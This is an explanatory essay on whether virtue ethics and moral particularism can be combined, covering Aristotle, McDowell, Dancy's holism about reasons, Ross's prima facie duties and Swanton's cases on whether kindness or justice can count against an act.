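# Virtue Ethics and Moral Particularism: Whether They Can Be Combined, and How Moral Judgement Can Be Taught

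## What virtue ethics and moral particularism claim

Virtue ethics is a family of moral theories that treat virtue as basic and explain other moral notions in terms of it. Moral particularism is the view that moral thought and judgement do not depend on moral principles. Virtue ethicists and particularists both distrust rules and rely on judgement of the particular case, so the two views seem to fit together. The question is whether one person can consistently hold both, and what the answer means for teaching people to judge well. In 2008 Rebecca Stangl of the University of Virginia posed a dilemma for virtue ethicists who accept radical particularism.

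### Virtue and practical wisdom

A virtue is an excellent and settled trait of character, a disposition to notice, feel, choose and act well in some sphere of life. A trader who never cheats her customers behaves as an honest person would, but she is not honest if her only reasons are that honesty is good for business or that she fears the inspector. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), an honest person refrains from cheating because it would be dishonest. She treats "that would be a lie" as a strong reason against saying something, though perhaps not an overriding one. She also gives some weight to "that would be the truth" as a reason for saying something, but she can be honest without tactlessly saying everything that is true.

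An honest person shows her honesty even when nobody is asking her to tell the truth. She prefers honest friends and colleagues, brings up her children to be honest, and is not amused by certain stories of clever swindles. Because honesty affects so much of what a person does and feels, an observer who has seen one honest act, or even a run of similar ones, has little ground for calling someone honest without knowing her reasons. A single lie is equally weak evidence that someone is dishonest. Sandis (2021), in *Virtue Ethics and Particularism*, gives the example of a resistance member who lies to the Nazi officer at the door, and compares honesty with the fragility of a glass, which is still fragile even if it survives a fall onto a pillow.

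People have virtues to different degrees. Someone who is honest and kind even in demanding situations may be less honest about her family origins, or less kind to strangers with certain accents. Apart from such blind spots, virtue ethicists identify two general ways of falling short of full virtue, one in desire and one in understanding.

Suppose a woman sees that she must admit a mistake because hiding it would be dishonest, but she admits it only after overcoming the wish to keep quiet. Following Aristotle, virtue ethicists call this continence, which means doing what is right by overcoming a contrary desire. They rank it below full virtue, which would lead her to admit the mistake wholeheartedly. This ranking can seem backwards, since people usually admire those who do right when it is hard. The answer, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot, is that whether difficulty makes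 an act more admirable depends on where the difficulty comes from. If a very poor woman sees someone drop a full purse and returns it, her poverty makes the act harder and more admirable. If returning it is hard simply because she wants to keep what isn't hers, the difficulty comes from a flaw in her character and earns her no extra credit.

A good-hearted person can also lack understanding. A nice child has generous and compassionate impulses but often makes a mess of acting on them, because he does not know how to bring about the good he intends or is mistaken about what would be good for the other person. Aristotle calls such impulses natural virtue. Full virtue also requires practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the understanding that lets a person see what matters in a situation and act well in it. On the Aristotelian view, a man who is generous "to a fault", or a woman whose compassion led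 her to tell a lie she should not have told, has the impulse without the wisdom, and so does not yet have the virtue. People blur this distinction when they describe such cases as if a virtue had made its owner act badly.

Part of what the wise adult has and the nice adolescent lacks is experience of people and of how actions turn out. She does not, for example, think it kind to hide a painful truth from someone who needs to know it. She can also tell which features of a situation matter more than others, and sometimes that only one of them matters at all. An adolescent who sees that honesty will put him at a disadvantage tends to weigh that disadvantage against being honest, while a wise person may see that it doesn't count against honesty in that situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that nobody has yet specified in detail what this understanding consists of, which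 is a problem for anyone who hopes to teach it.

A philosopher can have a virtue theory, meaning an account of what the virtues are, without being a virtue ethicist. When someone plainly needs help, a utilitarian will point out that helping maximises well-being, a deontologist (who bases ethics on duties) that it follows a rule such as doing as you would be done by, and a virtue ethicist that it is charitable or benevolent. The utilitarian may also define virtues as traits that produce good consequences, and the deontologist may define them as the traits of people who reliably do their duty, so both can have a virtue theory. Virtue ethicists, however, refuse to define virtue in terms of anything they consider more fundamental. The distinction between virtue ethics and virtue theory became necessary after Elizabeth Anscombe's article "Modern Moral Philosophy" heralded the revival of virtue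 ethics in the late 1950s, because Kantians and consequentialists responded by developing their own accounts of virtue.

### Standards and guides

Generalists, who oppose particularists, hold that morality is best understood through moral principles. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other because people want principles for different purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates this with two principles for investing in the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" may explain what successful investing is, but it barely helps someone decide what to buy. "Have a diversified portfolio" is much better advice, though it doesn't explain what success is.

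Moral principles divide in the same way into standards, which explain what makes acts right or wrong, and guides, which people do well to follow when deciding how to act. Utilitarians commonly treat the principle of utility as a standard and recommend everyday maxims, such as keeping promises, as guides. Kant seems to have meant his supreme principle, the categorical imperative, to be both. A particularist can therefore attack standards, guides or both, and an argument that succeeds against one does not necessarily succeed against the other.

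Some true general statements about morality are not principles in the sense at issue. If "murder" just means wrongful killing, then "murder is always wrong" is true but uninformative. Väyrynen notes in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* that particularists can accept such trivial truths, as well as rules of thumb that summarise how past cases have turned out. Generalists can accept that applying principles takes judgement. "Teachers should set work adjusted to each student's level of ability" gives teachers guidance, though they could not follow it mechanically. Even "no vehicles in the park", an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, leaves open whether a Jeep on a war memorial counts as a vehicle. Both sides can therefore agree that judgement is necessary, but they disagree about whether good judgement also depends on principles.

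### From exceptionless rules to Dancy

The most ambitious moral principles, such as the principle that breaking a promise is always wrong, allow no exceptions. Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher who has done most to develop particularism, argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that morality cannot consist of several principles like this, because they cannot allow for conflicting moral reasons. Suppose one principle makes all acts of type A wrong and another makes all acts of type B right. If someone performs an act of both types, one of the principles must be false. Yet people often face situations with real moral reasons on both sides, as when keeping a promise would mean failing to help someone in need. A theorist can avoid the problem by recognising only one principle, as classical utilitarians do, but must then claim that only one sort of consideration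 ever matters, which Dancy thinks is false.

W. D. Ross had already proposed a more modest view in 1930. He listed several "prima facie duties", including duties to keep promises, to be just, to show gratitude and not to cause harm. Each corresponds to a principle about what counts for or against an act, but none alone determines whether the act is right. On this view, the fact that an act would break a promise always counts against it, but the act may still be right if enough counts in its favour, as when the promise is trivial and breaking it would do someone great good. Ross did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do overall, but he did think that each duty bears on every case in which it comes up.

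Ross used "prima facie duty" to mean a real duty that other duties can outweigh, which philosophers now call a "pro tanto" ("to that extent") duty. His label has caused confusion because "prima facie" suggests a duty that appears at first glance and may vanish on inspection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates this other sense with a bluffing game whose rules permit players to lie. The players seem at first to have a duty not to lie, but on a closer look they have none. Ross later apologised for his choice of words.

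Dancy agrees with Ross that many considerations can pull in different directions, but rejects Ross's view that each consideration always counts the same way. He first offers a counter-example. If I promise not to keep my next three promises, he argues, my having made one of those three need not count in favour of keeping it. He also asks why anyone should expect a feature that counts one way in one case to count the same way in all others. If it counts differently elsewhere, some difference between the cases must explain why, but that explanation does not require the feature to make a fixed contribution.

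The remaining objection concerns knowledge. Ross believed that people see that a feature matters in a single case and grasp at once that it must matter everywhere. Dancy knows of only one way to support that step, which is to say that a feature matters in a case if it would decide the issue were it the only relevant feature. But any feature would do that, so the test cannot distinguish features that matter from those that don't. He likens it to working out what one footballer contributed to a win by asking how the match would have gone with no other players on the field.

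Dancy's conclusion is weaker than the phrase "no moral principles" suggests. He has championed a leading form of particularism which, as Väyrynen explains, allows that morality may display patterns that deserve to be called principles, but denies that moral thought and judgement would be impossible without them. Dancy calls principles "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need, and says that relying on them can lead people into error.

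### Reasons that change direction

The main argument for moral particularism rests on holism about reasons, the claim that a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be a reason against it, or no reason at all, in another. Philosophers call the direction in which a feature counts (for, against or neither) its valence.

Dancy's non-moral example concerns belief. Normally, if something looks red to me, that is a reason to believe that it is red. But if I also believe that I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. It no longer gives me any reason to believe that the thing is red, not even a slight one that is outweighed by my belief about the drug.

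An act is often morally better because it gives someone pleasure. But when the pleasure is a sadist's delight in his victim's pain, holists say it does not make the act better in any way, and many particularists say it makes the act worse. Ross could say instead that the pleasure counts in the act's favour but the harm outweighs it.

The argument from holism removes one reason to expect moral principles, but it does not show that there are none. Holism is a claim about what is possible, so a holist can grant that some features in fact count the same way every time. The changes in valence might also follow a rule. On one reading of Kant, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's happiness counts in favour of an act whenever it is consistent with the categorical imperative and counts for nothing otherwise. This reading combines holism about happiness with a strict principle.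 Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that did hold would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists respond that this depends on what goodness and rightness ultimately are, which holism does not settle.

Holism also depends on a distinction between a feature that favours an act and a condition that merely enables that feature to do so. If I promised to meet you, my promise favours going. If you had extracted the promise by threats, it might give me no reason to go. A generalist may conclude that my full reason is that I freely promised to do something that wasn't immoral. Dancy replies that this confuses two roles. My promise favours going, while the absence of threats is an enabling condition, without which the promise would not have been a reason. On his view, the generalist's longer description guarantees only that there is a reason somewhere inside it, and he sees no argument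 that reasons need such a guarantee.

The legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz disagrees. According to Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Raz holds that a reason for an act just is whatever counts in its favour, so anything relevant to evaluating the act must be part of the reasons for or against it. If he is right, the fact that the promise was freely given is part of the reason, and the complete reason never changes valence because it already includes whatever might have changed it. But reasons would then be such large bundles of facts that the same one would seldom occur twice, and it would be doubtful whether people ever act for reasons so complicated. Dancy's account is closer to what people say when asked why they went, which is that they promised.

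### Thick concepts and the strengths of particularism

The examples so far (a promise, a red appearance, a feeling of pleasure) concern features that one can describe without passing judgement. Thick concepts, such as "kind", "just" and "cruel", both describe and evaluate. Calling a remark cruel conveys something of what it was like and also criticises it. By contrast, "running" only describes, while "wrong" evaluates but conveys almost nothing about what the person did. Most names of virtues and vices are thick, so a virtue ethicist has a special interest in how far holism extends.

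Particularists differ in how strongly they oppose principles, and Cullity and Holton grade these positions by strength. In the table, a descriptive feature is one that can be stated without evaluating anything.

| Strength | What its holders deny | What they can still accept |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | That any finite list of descriptive conditions settles whether an act is right or wrong | Descriptive features that always count the same way, as promise-keeping does for Ross |
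| Stronger | That any descriptive feature always counts the same way | Thick features, such as cruelty, that always count the same way |
| Radical | That even thick features always count the same way | Trivial truths and rules of thumb |

Whether someone accepts moral principles does not determine whether they think a reason's valence (whether it counts for or against an action) can vary between cases. Raz and Roger Crisp agree that no general principle leads from descriptive conditions to a moral verdict, but they argue that reasons keep their valence. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defend principles but are prepared to let valence vary.

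The radical particularism in Stangl's dilemma is the view in the last row of the table, that even the justice or kindness of an act can change valence, so that an act may be worse for being just. Sandis reports that Stangl calls this view thick particularism. Dancy holds it and also claims that moral thought does not depend on principles, but a philosopher can accept that claim without accepting the radical view. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling, who are sympathetic to particularism, accept that the justice of an act is a reason in its favour.

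## Why the two views seem to belong together

Philosophers who link virtue ethics with particularism usually begin with Aristotle. His *Nicomachean Ethics* is the main source of modern virtue ethics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls him a plausible "forefather" of particularism. In 1979 John McDowell built on Aristotle's remarks about judgement to argue that no set of rules can capture what a virtuous person knows. Yet virtue ethicists from Aristotle onwards have also made general claims about how to act, so this affinity may be weaker evidence than it seems that the two views belong together.

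### Aristotle on exactness and perception

Early in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle warns his audience not to expect the same precision in every subject. Geometry allows proofs, but what is fine, just or good varies from case to case. Even good things can do harm, since some people have died because of their wealth or their courage. A teacher of ethics must therefore settle for conclusions that hold "for the most part".

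Modern moral theorists rarely settle for principles that hold only for the most part. Leibowitz (2013), in *Particularism in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, gives the debate over utilitarianism as an example. When critics describe an act that maximises utility but seems wrong, utilitarians either accept that the act is right or amend their theory, and none of them replies that the principle of utility is true for the most part.

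Aristotle holds that virtue lies in a mean between excess and deficiency, as courage lies between recklessness and cowardice, but he denies that anyone can work out what to do from this alone. A patient told only to take whatever a medical expert would prescribe still doesn't know which medicine to take. Anyone can get angry, Aristotle says, but it is hard to be angry with the right person, to the right extent and at the right time. How long to stay angry, and over what, depends on the particular facts, and "the decision rests with perception".

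Readers who stress this side of Aristotle also cite his remark about the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos (Vaccarezza, 2017, *An eye on particulars with the end in sight*). The ruler bent to fit the shape of the stone, and Aristotle compares it to a decree that fits actual events where no fixed rule would.

Aristotle does offer some general advice. People err towards cowardice more often than recklessness, so someone who wants to become courageous should usually lean towards boldness, as people straighten a warped stick by bending it the other way. Following this advice still takes judgement about one's own weaknesses.

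These passages are evidence against exceptionless rules about what to do overall, but they don't settle whether a single feature can change its valence. When wealth ruins a man, it may have done him some good and much more harm, or it may have been no good to him at all. "Wealth is good for the most part" is true on either description, but the valence of wealth has changed only on the second.

### McDowell's argument against codification

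Many moral philosophers first look for principles of right conduct and then define virtue as a disposition to follow them. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) instead starts by asking what a virtuous person is like and works from there to right conduct.

McDowell's example is a kind person, whom others can rely on to act kindly when the situation requires it. A lioness defending her cubs is reliable too, but she acts on instinct. A kind person acts because the situation requires it, so she must be aware that it does. McDowell concludes that she is reliably sensitive to a certain sort of requirement. He counts this sensitivity as knowledge and describes it as "a sort of perceptual capacity". She need not think of her act as kind, or even have the concept of kindness, as long as she sees the act as the thing to do.

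McDowell then argues that this sensitivity is the whole of the virtue. If someone needed the further incentive of a good reputation before she would help, her helping would not show kindness. A kind person's awareness of what the situation requires must therefore be her entire reason for acting. Since a virtue is the state that explains virtuous acts, and this awareness fully explains them, the virtue must be the sensitivity. McDowell also thinks that the separate virtues are aspects of one sensitivity, which would mean that nobody fully has one virtue without the others.

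McDowell, following Aristotle, holds that a person who fails to act well doesn't see the situation quite as the virtuous person does, because a contrary desire clouds his view. This is his answer to a possible objection, that two people can see a situation the same way and yet only one of them acts well. If that were so, virtue would require something besides seeing.

This answer relies on an unusual account of how virtuous people treat competing considerations. Suppose a soldier weighs the danger he faces as a reason to run away and decides that the reasons for staying are stronger. If he gives the danger some weight, he presumably also feels some inclination to run, and then he seems merely continent rather than courageous. McDowell says that for a courageous soldier, the reason for standing firm silences the danger rather than outweighing it, so that in that situation the danger is no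 reason at all to leave. The degree of danger can still affect whether courage requires him to stay.

McDowell opposes the picture on which a virtuous person knows a general principle, notices a fact about her situation, and deduces what to do. If virtue is knowledge, it seems that someone should be able to state what she knows, but McDowell finds it implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook would fit into such principles. However carefully someone wrote down her own outlook as a code, she would find cases where applying it mechanically struck her as wrong. She need not have changed her mind, because the code may never have captured what she thought.

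McDowell gives little direct argument for this claim. He spends more effort on one reason people resist it, the belief that rational judgement must follow a principle someone could formulate. To judge rationally is to judge consistently, and it can seem that only a principle could make a series of judgements consistent. He replies with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*.

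A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, and nobody can persuade him that he has made a mistake. His answers up to 1000 were the same as those of a pupil who would go on to write 1002, and both could have said "I'm adding 2 each time". This limited run of answers and remarks is also the only evidence for a mechanism in the mind that produces the right answers, which is how people tend to picture understanding a rule. Supposing that the mechanism exists therefore gives no extra ground for confidence about the next answer.

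McDowell thinks we are right to be confident about what people will write after 1000, but that we misunderstand what justifies our confidence. He quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who says that people go on using words in the same way because they share interests, feelings and a sense of what is similar to what. Nothing deeper guarantees their agreement. This thought can be dizzying, and McDowell suspects that people cling to the idea of rules because it seems to offer firmer support. Even arithmetic depends on shared human responses, so moral judgement can depend on them without being irrational.

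The same reasoning applies to disputes that argument can't settle. Suppose two friends disagree about whether a joke was cruel, and one of them says, "Don't you see?" McDowell holds that she may be detecting cruelty even if she couldn't, even in principle, state a formula for it that would prove her right. She can still appeal to reason without proof, by describing the joke in a way that brings out what her friend missed or by reminding him why people care about cruelty.

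He makes a related point about learning. A pupil sees a few examples, hears some explanation of why each response was right, and then copes with new cases. It is remarkable that so little instruction is enough, but it would be just as remarkable if the pupil had used the same examples to guess a universal formula that her teacher couldn't state.

McDowell also explains how a virtuous person decides without a code. A woman misses an enjoyable party to comfort a friend in trouble. Her act makes sense given her concern for her friends and her awareness that this one needs comfort. But other concerns might also apply that evening, and a fixed ranking of concerns would be another code. She chooses to comfort her friend because she sees the friend's trouble as the salient fact. McDowell concludes that a person knows what to do "not by applying universal principles but by being a certain kind of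 person".

Many philosophers would object that knowledge alone never moves anyone to act, so what McDowell calls perception must combine ordinary awareness of a fact with a desire. He replies that the woman's concern for her friends can't be the missing desire, because she would have had the same concern if she had thought she ought to be elsewhere. Her whole conception of how to live can't be that desire either, because without a code nobody can specify that conception apart from the way she sees particular situations. The objectors therefore fail to divide her state into a neutral perception and a separate desire. This reply depends on the claim that her outlook can't be codified, so it can't also serve as evidence for that claim.

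Wittgenstein's arithmetic example supports the view that people can judge rationally without a formula, but it gives no reason to think that ethics lacks one. "Add 2" is itself a rule that anyone can write down, even if understanding it depends on shared human responses. For the claim that ethics lacks a formula, McDowell relies on the experience that moral codes go wrong in cases their authors didn't foresee. This is good evidence, though a defender of codes can still hope that a better code would handle those cases.

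McDowell's position also leaves room for some general formulas. He says in a note that if general considerations recommend a universal formula, its terms will give rise to hard cases. "Do what is kind" fits that description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDowell has deeply influenced particularists but tends not to call himself one.

### Acts that are always wrong

Aristotle makes some claims that allow no exceptions. He says that not every action has a mean, and that the names of some actions, such as adultery, theft and murder, already imply that they are bad. On his view, nobody can commit adultery rightly by choosing the right woman, time and manner.

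A particularist might dismiss the ban on murder as trivially true because of what "murder" means. The ban on adultery is harder to dismiss this way, because the word "adultery" conveys a good deal about what someone did. A married man who learns that adultery is always wrong has learned something that could guide him.

Terence Irwin argued in 2000 that Aristotle was not a particularist, and Leibowitz cites him among those who take this passage as a sign that Aristotle thought morality could be codified. Leibowitz disagrees, but he and Irwin also mean different things by particularism. Irwin is concerned with normative priority, or whether judgements about particular cases take precedence over general principles, while Leibowitz is concerned with whether philosophers can explain why acts are right or wrong without exceptionless principles.

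On Leibowitz's reading, Aristotle addresses people whose upbringing already enables them to recognise right acts, much as native speakers can recognise a grammatical sentence without knowing the rules of grammar. They can then use the doctrine of the mean to explain why those acts are right. Suppose Ms Smith gives $100,000 to cancer research. Her gift is generous because she chose to make it and it was neither stingy nor extravagant for someone of her means. People who already know that the gift was right can cite its generosity to explain why. Its generosity alone doesn't prove that it was right, since a more urgent cause might have needed the money.

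Leibowitz thinks that wrong acts need not all be explained in the same way. Some are wrong because they are excessive or deficient, while others have no mean at all. The classicist Sarah Broadie asks what someone does too much or too little of when he agrees to sell secrets to a foreign power. Leibowitz answers that in an ordinary case of treason there is no right amount for the traitor to exceed or fall short of. Some acts may be so plainly wrong that nobody who understood them would ask for an explanation.

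This reading explains why Aristotle can discuss the mean at length without offering a code, but he still makes general claims, such as that adultery is always wrong. Leibowitz's own account also includes a general claim with no exceptions, that no act can be right unless it lies in the mean on some relevant scale. He can reply that the real explanation still lies in the details of each case. That is a reasonable defence of particularism about explanation, but it doesn't support the stronger view that nothing counts the same way everywhere.

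Other interpreters also qualify the particularist reading. Price (2005), in *Was Aristotle a Particularist?*, begins by saying that Aristotle appears to think ethical principles can't be codified, and notes that his concrete, positive principles hold only for the most part. Since positive principles tell people what to do, this leaves open whether prohibitions on certain acts also hold only for the most part.

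Vaccarezza calls Aristotle a "qualified generalist". She agrees that practical wisdom requires a grasp of particulars that no fixed set of rules could supply. But she thinks it also requires a view of general ends, which people can state as well as pursue. She disagrees with McDowell and holds that both the general premise of a practical syllogism, about the end, and the particular premise, about the situation, can be written down. She also points out that readers took Aristotle to be a generalist for centuries, which suggests that modern philosophers may have found in him the emphasis they were looking for.

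But a statement of a general end need not be a code. Someone can write down that a human life should include friendship and justice without being able to say what friendship requires on a particular evening. So although Vaccarezza's reading conflicts with McDowell's claim about the general premise, it fits his view that no list of principles replaces perceiving what matters.

### Rules drawn from the virtues

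The virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse showed in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) that virtue ethics can supply rules. Each virtue word yields an instruction, such as "do what is honest", and each vice word yields a prohibition, such as "do not do what is cruel". She calls these v-rules. Applying them still takes practical wisdom, since a person has to know what honesty involves before she can follow the rule about it.

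V-rules therefore fit McDowell's view that no one can apply a moral outlook mechanically, but they fit radical particularism less easily. Someone who always lets "do what is honest" guide her treats an act's honesty as a reason for doing it. If honesty could sometimes count against an act, she would have to check whether it did in each case before following the rule, which would then be at most a rule of thumb.

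Chappell argues in *Virtues and rules* that philosophers have exaggerated the contrast between following rules and having inner virtue. Rules can be absolute or allow exceptions, and they can be as vague as "play nicely" or as specific as "don't steal sweets from babies". Some help people decide what to do, while others explain afterwards why an act was right, even if the person who acted never thought of the rule. The criticism that rule-following is mechanical is strongest against someone who insists on a specific, absolute rule when nothing is at stake. Chappell's example is a man who insists on paying a library fine just because it is due, although nobody minds whether he pays.

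Even strict obedience to a specific rule can be admirable. According to tradition, the Carthaginians made their prisoner Marcus Atilius Regulus swear to win the Roman Senate's agreement to a proposed treaty or return to be killed, and then sent him to Rome. He did not try to persuade the Senate, and he went back to face torture and death. Chappell notes that most commentators have seen him as a noble man whom threats could not control, though one could call what he did rule-worship.

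How much a virtuous person thinks about rules also depends on the virtue. Asking "What would be just here?" is nearly always sensible, but asking how to be self-forgetful is self-defeating. Love falls between the two, since choosing a good birthday present takes thought but affection often needs to be spontaneous. Chappell allows that some virtues may require absolute rules, such as rules against rape or torture, and that a virtuous person would normally not even consider committing an atrocity.

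Chappell compares virtues with crafts to explain how rules can matter without being the foundation of ethics. A bridle-maker follows many rules about leather, tools and the shape of a horse's head in order to make good bridles. It would be absurd for her to make bridles in order to follow the rules. But some of the rules help define the craft, so anyone who ignored them completely would no longer be making bridles. Similarly, keeping certain rules may be part of being just, and not only a means to it.

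One of Chappell's arguments draws too strong a conclusion. If one person has a reason to act in certain circumstances, anyone exactly like her in exactly the same circumstances has the same reason. Chappell infers that every reason is a rule, and that particularists and generalists differ only about how detailed the rules are. But a rule that mentions every detail of a situation includes facts irrelevant to why the act is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both sides generally refuse to count such a rule as a moral principle, partly because it explains nothing.

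Chappell has a stronger objection to Dancy's claim that moral judgement doesn't depend on principles. People may be able to judge without principles, but that doesn't show that this is a good way to judge. They often reach their best judgements by thinking about how principles bear on a case, as when someone considers that he promised to be somewhere but now faces an emergency. A particularist can reply that this person is only comparing two reasons. To settle the matter, one would have to show that the general principle helps him see something he would otherwise miss.

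### Hooker's charge of incompatibility

In *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad* (1999), Brad Hooker objects more directly to combining the two views. He says many virtue ethicists hold that a trait is a virtue because it helps the individual or the species to flourish, and that an act is permissible if the virtues would allow it. Both claims are general. Particularists deny that permissible acts have anything in common beyond being permissible and what follows trivially from that. Hooker concludes that the theories are incompatible, although some particularists speak warmly of virtue ethics.

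Hooker's charge has force against a virtue ethicist who intends both claims as informative standards. It is weaker against one who accepts the claim about permissible acts but doesn't use it to explain why they are permissible. Leibowitz makes this point about a similar formula, that an act is right if and only if a fully virtuous person might do it. The formula may be true, but a virtuous person chooses an act because it is right, so citing her choice doesn't explain what makes it right. An explanation has to cite the features of the act and the situation that she noticed.

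The claim about flourishing is harder for a particularist to set aside, since it is meant to explain why honesty or courage is a virtue. But it concerns traits of character, and a philosopher could accept it while denying that any feature of an act always counts the same way. McDowell's version of virtue ethics also largely avoids the charge, because he offers no general test of right action that someone could apply without already seeing situations as a virtuous person does. Hooker's argument therefore rules out only some combinations of the two theories.

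### Three claims behind the affinity

*A Defense of a Particularist Research Program* (Leibowitz 2008) lists seven theses that philosophers have called "particularism", including claims about moral psychology, reasons and principles. The supposed affinity between particularism and virtue ethics can likewise mean any of three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that applying rules takes judgement. Aristotle's remarks about anger and medicine support it. So does Wittgenstein's example that even the rule "add 2" doesn't determine the next number for someone who lacks the ordinary sense of how to go on. But generalists accept this claim too, so it gives no reason to prefer particularism. Hooker points out that followers of Ross, who don't rank the moral duties, need judgement to decide which one matters most in a particular case.

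A stronger claim is that no finite code captures right action. Aristotle and McDowell both give good reasons for believing this, though neither proves it. Someone who accepts the claim need not reject principles. The claim is compatible with v-rules, with Ross's list of duties, and with Aristotle's ban on adultery, since a few exceptionless prohibitions don't add up to a complete guide to life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a view, which it associates with Richard Holton, on which every moral truth has a principle that explains it but no finite set of principles explains them all.

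The most radical claim is that no feature has a fixed valence. McDowell's account of courage offers some support for changes of valence, because danger is normally a reason to leave but is no reason at all when courage requires someone to stay. However, danger is a descriptive feature, so the example falls well short of showing that every feature can change valence. *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* (Cullity, 2002) sets out an intermediate view on which only some descriptive considerations vary in valence.

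Neither Aristotle nor McDowell shows that the kindness or justice of an act can count against it. McDowell's account even suggests the opposite, because he is attracted to the idea that a genuine virtue produces only right conduct. If real kindness never leads anyone to act wrongly, it is hard to see why it would make an act worse. A virtue ethicist can accept what both philosophers say about judgement and still hold that justice and kindness always count in an act's favour.

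## Whether justice or kindness can count against an action

Stangl's dilemma applies only to virtue ethicists who think justice or kindness can make an act worse. Few philosophers have defended this view. In *Particularism and Default Valency* (2007), Kirchin knew of only two defenders, Dancy and himself, although Christine Swanton had published two examples supporting it in 2001. The view needs convincing examples, because most cases in which kindness leads someone to act wrongly have a simpler explanation.

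### Outweighing and reversal

A nurse pauses to comfort a frightened patient and so reaches another patient, whose heart has stopped, a minute late. This was kind, but she shouldn't have done it. The natural explanation is that her kindness counted in favour of pausing, but the emergency far outweighed it. Anyone who thinks kindness always counts in an act's favour can accept this explanation.

Thick particularists claim that an act's kindness is sometimes one of the things wrong with it, making it worse than a similar act without the kindness. That isn't true of the nurse, because keeping the second patient waiting while she finished a crossword would have been worse.

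Kindness might also count neither for nor against an act in a particular case. One such case would refute the claim that kindness always counts in favour of an act, but it would not show that an act can be worse for being kind.

People can agree about what the nurse should have done while disagreeing about what her kindness contributed, so the verdict alone is no evidence for thick particularism. It is more useful to compare her act with a similar one that lacks the kindness, though even this isn't decisive, because on Dancy's view changing one feature can change what the others contribute.

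### Dancy's argument for including thick features

The argument for thick particularism begins with holism, the view that what a reason contributes generally depends on the rest of the situation. If holism is true and an act's cruelty is a reason, anyone who thinks cruelty is an exception should explain why. The obvious explanation is that "cruel" criticises as well as describes, so an act's cruelty must count against it.

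Dancy rejects this explanation. He thinks nobody can split a thick concept into a description and a separate evaluation. Philosophers who agree with him usually accept that kind acts may have little in common descriptively, since it can be kind to stay or to leave, to speak or to keep quiet. Kirchin reports that Dancy sees no reason why the evaluative side of the concept must stay fixed when the descriptive side varies so much.

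Dancy's example is the word "lewd", which usually expresses disapproval. But someone may also use it to say that a display was just what the occasion called for, or to express a mixture of titillation and embarrassment. According to Väyrynen (2011), in *Thick Concepts and Variability*, Dancy holds that someone who has mastered a thick concept understands the whole range of attitudes that go with it.

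If Dancy is right, the meaning of "kind" does not guarantee that kindness always counts in favour of an act. He still needs cases in which kindness doesn't count in favour. In his best-known case, a torturer is sweating over his work. Wiping his brow may be considerate, but Dancy thinks that this is hardly a reason to do it, because the torturer's other activities prevent what would normally be a reason from being one. Dancy also suggests that a cruel response may sometimes be exactly what the circumstances call for. Kirchin imagines someone who won't learn how she has treated others until she feels the same distress herself.

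The torturer case, as Dancy describes it, shows at most that being considerate can count for nothing. The cruelty case would be a full reversal, but it is doubtful whether the response is cruel. Väyrynen takes cruelty to involve something like enjoying the suffering one causes. A teacher who makes a bully feel what his victims felt, but takes no pleasure in it, may be harsh without being cruel. If she enjoys it, that seems to make the lesson worse. Kirchin admits that such examples may be controversial.

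### Swanton's two cases

Swanton (2001), in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action*, describes two cases in more detail, and reuses them in her 2003 book *Virtue Ethics: A Pluralistic View*. In one, a man called Tim is enjoying a sophisticated discussion of moral theory at a conference when he notices a lonely-looking stranger from overseas whose English is too poor for him to join in. Tim leaves the discussion to talk to him, but the conversation is difficult and Tim does not enjoy it. The stranger could have done more to amuse himself, and his hangdog look reflects a rather weak, spoiled approach to life. Tim is always sacrificing his own interests. He has resolved to protect himself more and to encourage others to do their share of burdensome tasks, but he keeps breaking the resolution. Swanton concludes that the kindness of his act counts against it.

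Someone who thinks that kindness always counts in favour of an act will say that Tim did the stranger some good but sacrificed too much to do it. Swanton could answer that the sacrifice isn't separate from the kindness, because Tim's weakness is that he can't stop doing kind things. But Tim resolved only to stop sacrificing himself. If he had been bored by the discussion and glad to leave it, the same kind act would not have broken his resolution. This suggests that the self-sacrifice, rather than the kindness, made his act worse. A holist can still say that the self-sacrifice is the condition that turns the kindness into a reason against the act. Nothing in the case rules this out, but the simpler explanation doesn't require kindness to change valence.

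In Swanton's other case, a mother wants her children to be more generous and to care less about fairness when little is at stake. She knows she worries too much about justice herself, and she resolves to teach them this lesson at the next opportunity. By family tradition, whoever cuts a cake chooses last. Her older son cuts it carelessly and, without noticing, takes the biggest piece. Her younger son looks delighted with the smaller one. Instead of praising him, she tells his brother that the division was unjust and makes the boys swap. Swanton says the intervention is just, but its justice is "wrong-making" because it expresses the obsessive, weak quality of the mother's behaviour.

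Sandis objects that this sounds like a just deed done from a bad motive. A person who does what happens to be just without any regard for justice isn't acting justly. On his reading, the fault lies in the mother's character, and the case doesn't show that justice can count against an act.

Swanton offers a partial answer by distinguishing a virtuous act from an act that comes from a virtuous state of character. She takes the distinction from Aristotle, who observes that someone can put a few words together correctly by accident, or with another person's prompting, without being literate. Similarly, Swanton holds that an act can be just because it conforms to legitimate rules of procedure, whatever the agent's state of mind. The mother's intervention can therefore be just even if she does not act from justice.

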